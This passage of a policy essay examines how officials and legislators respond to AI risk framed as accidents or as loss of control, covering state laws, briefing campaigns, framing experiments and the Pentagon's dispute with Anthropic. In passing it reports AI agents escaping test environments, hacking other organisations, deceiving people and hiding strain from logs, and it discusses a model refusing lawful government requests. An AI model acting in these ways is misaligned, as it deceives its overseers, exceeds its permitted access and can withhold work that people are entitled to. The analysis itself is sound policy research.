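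The accord may not show officials choosing a familiar remedy, because a company executive proposed it. Gold (2026) reported in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* that the idea came from a conversation involving Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, at a state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg then circulated a draft, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped gather support. Representatives of Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House lunch but did not sign.

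Zuckerberg had distanced Meta from calls to slow AI development, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic had made such calls, but both could agree to audits. Audits may therefore have been chosen mainly because the companies found them acceptable, and only secondarily because officials already knew them. That might also explain why every binding review of AI proposed in Washington had become voluntary, as Constantin (2026) found earlier in September in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*.

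Familiarity probably helped with speed. A director of a large company already knows what an external auditor and a board committee do, so one page was enough. On Kingdon's account, this kind of proposal is likely when officials and executives have a week to respond to a run of alarming incidents.

### What three states require

State legislators chose similar remedies and made them compulsory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a document explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

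New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) explains that the law applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and a first violation can cost up to $1 million. Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

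California and New York therefore require incident reports but not audits, while the federal accord has audits but no duty to report incidents. Illinois goes furthest in combining the two. Incident reports let the government learn about failures that have already happened. An auditor might find a weakness before it causes harm, but only if they know what to look for.

The states borrowed only part of the aviation system that Arnold and Toner held up as a model. After an air crash, the airline must preserve the wreckage and the flight recorders, and federal investigators work out the cause and publish it. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that the state AI laws require developers to report incidents but don't specify what investigation follows or what evidence developers must keep. For an AI agent, that evidence might include its activity logs, the instructions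 it received and the exact version of the model. A developer could report a break-in on time but no longer have the evidence investigators need.

How much the laws achieve will depend on details like these. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance in the rest of the United States and abroad. Hood would expect this, because copying California is safer for another state's officials than designing their own approach.

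### Bans and limits on capability

The obvious remedy for an unreliable machine is to make it more reliable. When regulators ground an aircraft or withdraw a medicine, it is usually because that particular product has failed, and the manufacturer can try again. An engineer has no reason to object to a more powerful turbine if its controls are adequate. So people who describe AI danger as a reliability problem will not readily propose limiting how capable AI may become or banning its development.

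In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. In Stone's terms, the bill treats building such a system as the wrongful act, however careful the developer is.

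The bill does badly on Kingdon's criteria. It would be expensive for an industry on which much of the stock market depends, and it conflicts with the value many officials place on innovation. It is also hard to draft because no superintelligent system exists yet, so a law has to identify one by early signs that existing products may share. Reason (November 2026) made that objection in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. Casar has since said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress.

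The other proposal came from OpenAI, whose leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, suggested on 30 November that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) that the limits would change over time, and that a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. This resembles drug approval, in which a new medicine has to pass one stage of trials before entering the next.

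A limit of this kind needs a way to measure capability, and OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model predicts the i-th word of an N-word passage with probability pᵢ, its perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ). A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

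Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, offering to collaborate but arguing that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Relying on it would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks and can make it more capable without improving its predictions. Motor racing regulators had a similar problem when a limit on engine size encouraged designers to get more power from small engines.

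Governments already limit speed, pollution and nuclear warheads, so a diplomat who had worked on arms control might find a capability limit more familiar than a software audit. But warheads can be counted, whereas the exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic shows that even the companies do not yet agree on what to count in an AI model. Until they do, a capability limit will fail Kingdon's test of feasibility, whatever officials think of the danger.

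### Laws about failures people can observe

Some people think the familiar remedies are better law, as well as easier to pass. Kasirzadeh (2025), a philosopher and AI researcher, made this case in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, published in the magazine Tech Policy Press, arguing that legislation can target specific, observable failures without requiring lawmakers to decide whether a superintelligence scenario is plausible. Citizens can agree that self-driving cars should obey the speed limit even if they never agree on the probability of extinction.

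The argument is practical because a company can show that its product meets a measurable standard, while a promise to prevent doomsday is almost impossible to check. The law would also recognise the expertise of software-security specialists and safety engineers. Kasirzadeh wanted compulsory robustness tests for safety-critical systems, a confidential database of near misses like the one in aviation, and expert bodies to audit models and replicate companies' claims.

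Kasirzadeh also worked with Balint Gyevnar to review 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety published up to November 2023. They found that only a very small fraction dealt explicitly with extinction, while about two-thirds proposed or tested practical ways to reduce a risk. Lawmakers would therefore have plenty of research to draw on, though the risks in those papers may not be the most important ones, since researchers tend to study what they can measure.

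One objection is that fixes for present systems may not work on much more capable ones. Kasirzadeh answers that safety engineering has always been incremental, and that early aircraft inspections grew into strict airworthiness rules over decades of learning from failures. This is persuasive for failures that society can survive and study. Aviation regulators learned from hundreds of crashes, none of which stopped them from writing new rules. People who fear losing control of AI think the first serious failure could be too large to learn from, so the history of aviation does not resolve their concern.

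The division between observable failures and superintelligence scenarios is less sharp than when Kasirzadeh wrote. AI agents have left their test environments and entered other organisations' computers, and the accord says that models should not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An official can enforce a rule against this without deciding whether the model had goals of its own.

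SB 53 goes further by requiring developers to report critical safety incidents that include a model using deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. This is close to the behaviour of the agent that kept the signs of strain out of its logs, and California dealt with it through an ordinary reporting duty. However, if a model deceives its developer successfully, the developer won't know there is anything to report.

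## How legislators respond to different accounts of AI risk in briefings and experiments

Describing AI danger in the language of accidents may plausibly work well with officials, but hardly anyone has measured how they react to it. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites only one earlier study of US policymakers' opinions on AI, a survey of 690 local officials. The best experiment on legislators tested other ways of describing AI. The most extensive evidence on the loss-of-control framing comes from campaigners, who had no comparison group.

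### Six emails to 7,300 offices

In late 2021, two of the political scientists behind the survey of state legislators also ran a field experiment, which tests people in the course of their ordinary work. With a nonpartisan AI think tank, they emailed all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States to invite them to a webinar on AI. Each legislator was sent one of six versions of the email, chosen at random (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*).

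Each version combined one kind of content with one frame. The content was a story, expert information with a fact sheet, or, as the control, background on the think tank with a link to its website. The frame emphasized either economic and technological competition over AI or its social and ethical consequences. One story described growing competition between the United States and China. Another described how facial recognition software had led police to arrest the wrong man, Robert Williams.

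In *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by counting clicks on the story or fact sheet and registration for or attendance at the webinar. They found that stories raised engagement by 34 percent over the control and expert information raised it by 28 percent, results they treat as equal. The ethics frame did as well as the competition frame, regardless of party.

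These are relative increases. If 3 offices in 100 engaged with the control email, a 34 percent increase would make it about 4. A click shows that the email made somebody in the office curious, but that person may have been an intern or may have clicked to disagree. The control email also gave readers less to click on, which could explain part of the increase. A legislator can also attend a webinar without believing what the speakers say, let alone voting for it.

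Neither the ethical frame nor the frame about competition with China was about accidents or loss of control. The story about Williams comes close to an accident, because a machine made an error, people relied on it, and someone suffered. Legislative offices were as interested in ethical content like this as in competition with China, which is mildly encouraging for advocates who want to talk about failures. But a reader could just as easily have taken the story to be about policing.

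In the experiment, engagement was also higher in legislatures with more staff and resources, and in states that had not yet passed laws on AI. So advocates may get the most attention where officials have time to read but haven't made up their minds. Many legislators have since made up their minds, so the results may not hold for them.

### What members of Congress repeated

In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) compared 4.9 million public Twitter messages about AI from 2017 to 2019 with the 1,477 that members of Congress posted, to see which frames spread over time. Schiff searched the messages for words belonging to three frames: innovation, ethics and competition with other countries. Schiff then estimated how many more messages Congress posted in a week when the public posted one standard deviation more than usual.

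| Frame | Congress's messages in an average week | Extra messages when the public posted more | Increase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All messages about AI | 6.66 | 1.49 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 2.28 | 0.46 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 1.98 | 0.26 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.81 | 0.03 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

The p-value is the probability of finding a link at least this strong if no link existed. By the usual standard of 0.05, the public seemed to influence Congress on AI in general and on innovation, but not on ethics or competition. Schiff suggests that policymakers may listen only to messages they already consider fitting. However, the estimates for innovation and ethics are close enough that chance could explain the gap, and news events could have prompted both the public and Congress to post.

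The ethics frame went from almost none of Congress's AI messages to about half in three years, apparently without much prompting from the public. Schiff includes safety in this frame, along with bias, transparency and human rights, so the study can't separate the accident framing from arguments about fairness. Schiff notes that a distinct "AI safety" frame became popular only later.

Talking about a problem commits a legislator to very little. Schiff's *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, a separate study of the federal AI agenda, found that broad statements about ethics often failed to lead to specific policies. Possible reasons include a lack of technically feasible solutions and limits on what agencies can do. These reasons resemble Kingdon's criteria for which proposals survive, and they would apply equally to officials who talk about extinction.

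### ControlAI in the British Parliament

ControlAI, which wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, has done roughly the opposite of what advocates of the accident framing recommend. Its statement for British parliamentarians mentions human extinction in the first sentence. The first MPs and aides to see the statement all said that nobody would sign it.

*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025) describes briefings given by García Martínez, who led the work, to more than 70 parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. They were divided fairly evenly among the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Most knew AI only from occasional chatbot use, and one aide thought ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". García Martínez reports that one in three of the parliamentarians the group met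 went on to support it publicly.

ControlAI had held 140 introductory briefings by February 2026, 126 of them with parliamentarians in person and the rest with staff alone, and had more than 100 supporters (García Martínez, 2026, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*). By 5 May it had 125 supporters, nearly 9 percent of all parliamentarians in the United Kingdom (lgonza, 2026, *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*). Another British campaign, Zero Hour, took about five and a half years to get 246 parliamentarians to back its climate and nature bill, though it asked them to support specific legislation.

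These numbers are strong evidence against the idea that legislators will refuse to sign a statement containing the word "extinction". They are much weaker evidence that talking plainly about extinction persuaded anyone, because of what the statement says and how the briefers presented it.

The statement's first sentence reports that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies have called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority. They did say this, so a cautious MP can sign without personally predicting extinction. Signatories then make their own claim that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". The statement ends by asking the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI. An MP who dislikes talk of extinction could still support the security claim and a rule the government had already promised.

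García Martínez advises against simply telling a legislator that AI could wipe out humanity, because the listener will ask how, and a campaigner lacks the authority to answer convincingly. The briefers instead gave legislators the list of signatories to the experts' statement to read. Some recognized names on it, and "Oh, there's even Bill Gates" was a common reaction.

The briefers also used the engineering framing. They pointed out that builders must show that a bridge can carry several times its expected load, drug companies must put new medicines through several phases of trials, and regulators certify aircraft before they carry passengers. They argued that if AI is comparably dangerous, its developers should have to prove that it is safe too. They also cited opinion polls, newspaper articles and experiments in which AI models had schemed against their developers. Because the briefings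 combined famous names, familiar safety rules and loss of control, nobody can tell from the signatures which of these persuaded legislators to sign.

Colleagues' names probably mattered as well. García Martínez found the first ten supporters the hardest to get. After 40 or 50 politicians had signed, supporters began introducing the campaigners to other members, and support grew faster. According to lgonza, ControlAI won over about 48.5 percent of the politicians it met over the whole campaign who weren't already supporters, up from the May 2025 figure of one in three. The wording seems to have stayed the same, so the increase more likely came from social proof, practice, repeated contact and alarming news. The two accounts may also have calculated the rate differently.

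García Martínez works for ControlAI. The second account comes from members of a group that some ControlAI staff founded, and they declare the conflict of interest. Despite this conflict, the signatures are public and easy to check. A larger problem is that legislators who accept a 45-minute meeting about the dangers of AI are probably more receptive than those who ignore the invitation. Most of the people ControlAI met were backbenchers or peers, who can sign a statement without having to act on it.

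Some supporters have done more than sign. On 8 January 2026, the Conservative peer Lord Fairfax opened a House of Lords debate by calling superintelligence "the most pressing issue facing humanity". Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026) records that ControlAI helped with the speech. Using the briefers' method on his colleagues, Lord Fairfax began with a warning from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, about AI that might evade human control, and then quoted the experts' statement. But he went further than the experts, who had called extinction risk a global priority, by saying it should be *the* global priority.

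In March 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel and 11 co-sponsors proposed an amendment, which ControlAI had helped to draft, to a cybersecurity bill. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, defined by the likelihood of large-scale damage to infrastructure, national security or human life. It would also require a report that considers superintelligence as a possible cause. These MPs accepted the extreme version of the danger, in which people lose control of AI, but the power they proposed resembles those that governments already hold for floods and epidemics.

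García Martínez also learned that legislators who are alarmed but offered no remedy don't know what to do. One interrupted a briefing to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" She now brings up practical next steps earlier. She had expected the meetings to differ greatly by party, but a legislator's background, such as training in computer science or a child who works in technology, seemed to matter more. On this evidence, an advocate may not need to describe AI risk in terms of accidents to reach both sides of the British Parliament.

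### Fifty to seventy meetings in Washington

In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, Orpheus and hath discuss about 50 to 70 meetings that Orpheus held with congressional staff in May and June 2023. Orpheus was then working with the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that published the experts' statement on extinction. This earlier campaigner was more cautious, speaking of "global security risks from advanced AI" and mentioning loss of control only as one item in a longer list.

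Most staff were curious, grateful for help with basic questions, and short of time, though Orpheus had half expected them to laugh. Some raised the extreme case themselves, with typical remarks like "I'm actually quite worried about SkyNet-like AIs", referring to the machine that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. These conversations took place within weeks of the White House briefing at which reporters laughed at a similar warning. Staff may find it easier to admit such a fear in a private office than on camera, so public ridicule may be a poor guide to what they think.

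But offices that were concerned rarely had a plan to act. Many staff were glad that somebody else was working on the problem and did not expect their member of Congress to work on it. Only about a tenth of the offices were thinking of introducing AI legislation or helping to write it. Orpheus counted about four people who cared a lot about extinction and were well placed to help advance a bill. Many others asked whether Orpheus had a draft bill for the licensing system under discussion, and Orpheus later regretted not bringing one.

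The staff's politeness makes these impressions hard to interpret. In a comment on *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a reader who had worked on AI policy in Washington said that offices hire many staffers for their skill at pretending to listen. Orpheus had given a similar caveat and put more weight on actions, such as introductions to colleagues and requests for comments on draft work.

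Comparing the two campaigns doesn't show that directness works better, because they differed in more than their message. ControlAI led with extinction and got signatures, while Orpheus played down loss of control and mostly got conversations. But ControlAI asked elected members to sign something, and Orpheus mainly met junior and mid-level aides, whom it did not ask to sign anything. The meetings also took place in different countries and up to three years apart. However, Orpheus decided afterwards that it should have emphasized loss of control more, and later reported more interest in hearing about AI that automates AI research.

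According to lgonza, Representative Ted Lieu was the only sitting legislator in the world who had signed a statement on AI extinction risk before ControlAI began. Yet he told Politico, in an interview that *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* quotes, that being scared of advanced models was not enough to legislate on, and that he also wanted to know which threat or harm a law was supposed to prevent. An advocate of the accident framing could answer that question more easily than someone predicting extinction, though a documented case of an AI system evading its operators would also be an answer.

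### Tests on the public

Researchers have tested messages about AI danger on ordinary people more often than on officials. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme. It recommends talking about closer harms, such as harms to jobs, relationships and mental health. These are mostly social harms, not engineering failures, so the result is evidence against leading with extinction but doesn't show that messages about accidents would work better.

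More recent work suggests using the two kinds of message in sequence. In July and August 2026, the opinion research firm Engagious ran focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women, who used a dial to register their reactions to messages. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) recommends that speakers start with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then describe how an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked other organisations and deceived people, and only then turn to future catastrophe. Accident language has had the advantage of real examples, but incidents like the OpenAI one weaken that advantage because they give speakers real examples of loss of control.

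Focus groups are small, and officials differ from the voters in them because officials have to defend a response to a problem rather than just agree that it is worrying.

### The missing experiment

A search of preprints and the web found no study comparing officials' reactions to the same danger described as an accident and as a loss of control. Such an experiment would be feasible, and the Schiffs' work provides most of the method.

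An experiment comparing the two accounts would have to use the same event in both. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) surveyed 120 AI experts and 400 American voters about 18 scenarios and classed accidents separately from existential risks. That division is natural in a survey, but in an experiment it would confuse the cause of a harm with its size. If officials preferred the accident account, it might only be because the disaster was smaller. The blackout caused by an AI agent in charge of power stations would avoid this problem, because both versions leave the same region without power.

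The remedy should also vary separately from the cause. Otherwise officials who disliked a ban might seem to dislike the loss-of-control framing. A think tank could send state legislators these five emails at random, labelling the blackout as hypothetical:

| Email | What the agent did | What the sender proposes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Failed in heat outside its tested range | Tests and incident reports |
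| B | Failed in heat outside its tested range | A ban on AI control of power stations |
| C | Pursued revenue and hid signs of strain | Tests and incident reports |
| D | Pursued revenue and hid signs of strain | A ban on AI control of power stations |
| E | No blackout; background on the sender | Nothing |

All five messages would have the same sender and length, and none would mention famous names. Each would offer a webinar and, as a more demanding measure than clicks, a draft bill on request. Staff in 2023 asked for draft bills without prompting, so a request is a realistic sign that an office is considering action. The researchers could then track which offices introduced or co-sponsored a bill in the next session.

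If officials asked for the draft more often after the accident versions (A and B) than after the loss-of-control versions (C and D), the accident framing would have an advantage whatever the remedy. If they asked equally often after the two versions with a moderate remedy (A and C), and much less often after B and D, the remedy would matter more than the description of the danger. The second result would fit Campbell and Kay's work on solution aversion, and it would mean that advocates could describe loss of control frankly as long as they asked for something moderate.

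The number of legislators limits how small a difference the experiment could detect. By the usual statistical standards, the smallest difference between two groups that a study can reliably find is about d = 2.8 √(2p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share who respond and n is the number in each group. With 7,300 offices divided among five emails, each framing would reach about 2,920. If 5 percent of offices normally responded, the experiment could detect a rise to about 6.6 percent, or roughly a third more. The Schiffs found an effect that large when they compared a story with a bland email. Reliably detecting a rise from 5 to 5.5 percent would take about 31,000 offices for each framing, more than four times as many as exist. A modest difference could therefore exist even if the experiment found none, and the same is true of the Schiffs' finding that ethics and competition did equally well.

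The researchers would also need a survey, because they cannot learn what officials believe from emails. Jacobson and colleagues heard from only 129 state offices, but other groups are easier to reach. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports that the Penta Group surveyed 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff. With a sample that size split in two, researchers could detect a gap of about 6 percentage points between the halves on a yes-or-no question. Pollsters also survey congressional aides, who number about 12,000, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026).

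The survey should ask officials how likely they think such a blackout is, which remedies they support, whether they would raise the subject with a superior, and whether they would trust the agent if it had passed all its tests. A framing would be a mixed success if it won more support but left officials satisfied with tests the system could recognise, and counting clicks would not reveal this.

Military officers and national security staff would need a separate study, since they may react differently to talk of machines that disobey. They are also harder to recruit in large numbers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) describes a survey in which a majority of national security experts put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate in pursuit of American leadership. The survey had only 111 respondents, including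 former under secretaries and retired generals or admirals. If a group that size were split between two framings, the experiment could detect only a gap of about 27 percentage points or more.

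## When officials reject the reliability argument

Since 2025 the Pentagon's leaders have cut back independent testing and stated in writing that speed matters more than caution. They have also excluded a supplier that called its own product too unreliable for one kind of weapon. Yet defence officials should be the easiest audience for an argument about unreliable machines. A weapon that fails can kill the soldiers who use it, and armed forces were testing equipment long before anyone worried about AI.

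### Fewer people to test weapons

The Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether weapons work in combat-like conditions. Congress created it in 1983, according to MeriTalk, and the Senate has to confirm its director.

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. A defence official told DefenseScoop that it had 94 staff before the order, 82 civilians and 12 military personnel. The order cut the civilian staff by 63 percent and added three military posts.

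Hegseth gave his reasons in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025). An internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that affected the department's ability to get the best systems to troops quickly. The office would keep its legally required work, and the department would save more than $300 million a year.

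Salaries can't explain most of that saving, because even at $250,000 each, the 52 civilian posts would cost only $13 million. Much of the rest probably came from contractors, whose support Hegseth ended within seven days, so the staff numbers understate the cut. The office lost 80 percent of its budget, according to a news report cited in a letter from Senator Warren's office (2026).

Hegseth's order does not mention AI, so he was not answering anyone's argument about it. But advocates of the reliability framing usually recommend independent testing, and this office had done it for four decades under a law Congress wrote for the purpose. Familiarity did not protect the testing once Hegseth saw it as a cause of delay.

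### The January 2026 memorandum

On 9 January 2026, Hegseth signed an AI strategy that his department, by then calling itself the Department of War, sent to its senior leaders. According to the strategy, "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026).

The strategy does not define "alignment". Hegseth may have meant a system's aims, as AI researchers do. But managers use the word for agreement between offices or policies, and he used "aligned" that way elsewhere in the document. The sentence comes in a passage about how quickly the department adopts AI, so either meaning is possible, though the researchers' meaning is more likely in a document about AI models.

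His instructions on testing are clearer. He listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate, along with slow contracting and hiring. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not in a statute. Officials are to weigh risks as if the country were at war, and to choose suppliers partly by whether their newest models can reach the armed forces within 30 days of public release. One of the strategy's seven leading projects will develop AI agents for work ranging from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes.

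If Hegseth meant alignment in the researchers' sense, he conceded that it was imperfect and decided that being slow was worse. He did not claim that the models were safe. More examples of AI failing would not rebut his position, because he had already allowed for failures. An advocate would have to show that the failures do more harm than the delay does.

### Anthropic's warning about autonomous weapons

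Dario Amodei was the first author of the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. A decade later, as chief executive of Anthropic, he used the same kind of language with the Pentagon.

The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

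In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that today's most advanced AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He thought such weapons might prove critical to national defence and did not oppose them in principle. He had offered to work with the department to make the models more reliable, but it had not accepted. In an earlier email, he had attributed the proposed limits to the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and said he was not second-guessing the department's expertise in running operations.

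Officials are unlikely to hear a purer engineering argument than this one. It came from the head of the company that built the system, who risked a large contract by making the argument.

When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold "any veto power" over the department. He said that if Anthropic did not agree to all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage government systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei called the two threats contradictory, since one treated the company as a danger and the other treated its product as essential.

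Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth also barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on most of its claims on 27 August, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and the only factor unique to Anthropic that it still relied on was "trust".

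A month later, the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), holding by two votes to one that the Pentagon had ample support for treating Claude as a national security risk. The rulings may differ partly because the statute in the California case covers sabotage by "an adversary", while the one in the Washington case covers sabotage by "any person". Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reports that the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the statute did not authorise the Pentagon's action.

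The case is still open. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case.

The Pentagon did not wait for the courts before moving work away from Anthropic. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that the department had already moved 90 percent of its classified AI work. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the rest would soon follow. Judge Lin's ruling left the department free to choose its suppliers, so even if Anthropic won completely in court,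 the department would not have to accept its limits.

### Separating reliability from the terms of use

Anthropic and the Pentagon were arguing about several things at once.

| Dispute | Anthropic's position | The Pentagon's position | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can Claude safely run a fully autonomous weapon? | Not yet, though research might change that | Hegseth called the concern understandable | Tests |
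| Should the government use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans? | No, even where current law allows it | It may use Claude for anything lawful | Political debate and legislation |
| Who sets the limits? | The government makes military decisions, but a supplier can refuse to sell for some uses | A supplier must not restrict lawful military operations | A contract, or a law |

Of the three disputes, only the one about weapons is mainly about reliability. If Anthropic built a perfectly reliable model, most of that dispute would disappear, but the other two would remain. Hegseth's public statement on 27 February dealt almost entirely with who sets the limits. He accused the company of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

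The dispute is weaker evidence against the reliability framing than it first appears. Manufacturers routinely tell armed forces what their equipment can't do. An engine's manual gives a maximum speed, but a pilot who exceeds it in an emergency has not broken a contract. Anthropic had written its judgement about reliability into the terms of use as a prohibition. Hegseth might have accepted the same judgement as advice, although his January strategy suggests he could also have read the advice and gone ahead anyway.

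The Pentagon had a reliability argument too. A system is reliable if it does what it is meant to do, and the two sides disagreed about what Claude was meant to do. If Claude refused a commander's lawful order to select a human target, Anthropic would say the system had worked, and the commander would say it had failed. The D.C. Circuit majority took the commander's view. It noted that Anthropic's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. A dispute over an overseas operation had then left the Pentagon "uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed and intended".

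At the hearing in May, two of the judges used the language of AI safety against Anthropic, an AI safety company. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as saying "the model is still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao as calling it "a fundamental black box".

Judge Lin thought the evidence for this was weak. The refusals the government cited came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The company could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. Amodei had also told the department that he had no objection to the overseas operation. Even so, some officials who are told that AI is unpredictable will probably conclude that they need a more obedient supplier rather than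 a more cautious weapons policy.

### The officials' best case

Delay can lead to deaths, as Trump implied when he accused Anthropic of "putting AMERICAN LIVES at risk". Suppose an AI system for shooting down missiles would save ten soldiers a month, and someone proposes six more months of tests. The delay would lead to 60 deaths, so the tests are worthwhile only if they would prevent more than that. During a war, an official could reasonably doubt that they would.

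Hegseth's strategy also rests on the idea that people find a system's faults by using it. He wants operators to use AI and give feedback "within days not years", with updates that arrive faster than an enemy can adapt. Statistics give this idea some support. If a system completes n independent trials without failing, one can be about 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below 3/n. Showing that it fails less than once in 10,000 uses therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. A small testing office would struggle to run that many, but the three million civilian and military staff who would get AI models under the strategy could run them in a morning.

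This works well for software that drafts reports, because mistakes do little harm and someone will probably notice them, but badly for an autonomous weapon, because each field trial is an attack and a failure may kill civilians. Rare disasters also affect whether delay is worthwhile. If the missile-defence system had a 1 in 100 chance of starting a clash that killed 10,000 people, the expected loss would be 100 lives, and six months of tests that removed the danger would be worth the 60 lives lost to the delay.

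Learning from use also depends on somebody recording what went wrong. The strategy requires measures of deployment speed, usage and "mission impact", but does not specifically require a count of failures. If the department replaces its models within 30 days of each new release, the count of successful trials has to start again each time.

The officials' argument about authority is harder to answer. Voters can remove a president who uses weapons recklessly, but not the head of Anthropic. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer wrote it for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Pentagon's position. A commander who has to wonder mid-operation whether the supplier will object has a real problem, even if the supplier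 is right about the technology.

### When the argument fails

Officials seem most likely to reject the reliability argument when its remedy delays something they want. In the case of the testing office, delay and cost appear to have been enough for them to reject it, even without a dispute with an outside company. The White House similarly postponed and softened Executive Order 14409 because companies complained.

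The argument is also less persuasive when officials believe they are in a race, even if they think they are ahead. Hegseth wrote that the United States must "build on its lead", and still treated slowness as the greater danger. Competition between suppliers also weakens the argument, because officials can easily ignore one supplier's warning when another will sell without giving it. Hegseth could tell Amodei that other companies had raised no such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon around the time Anthropic lost its place there.

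Distrust of the speaker can outweigh the content of the warning. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, then described the company in a memo as increasingly hostile "through the press". Judge Lin concluded that the government was punishing public criticism. The D.C. Circuit majority pointed out that the Pentagon had kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January, and acted only when he refused the contract term. On either account, the government was not acting on new evidence about how well Claude worked. Vance had already told his audience in Paris to be suspicious when large companies ask for safety rules.

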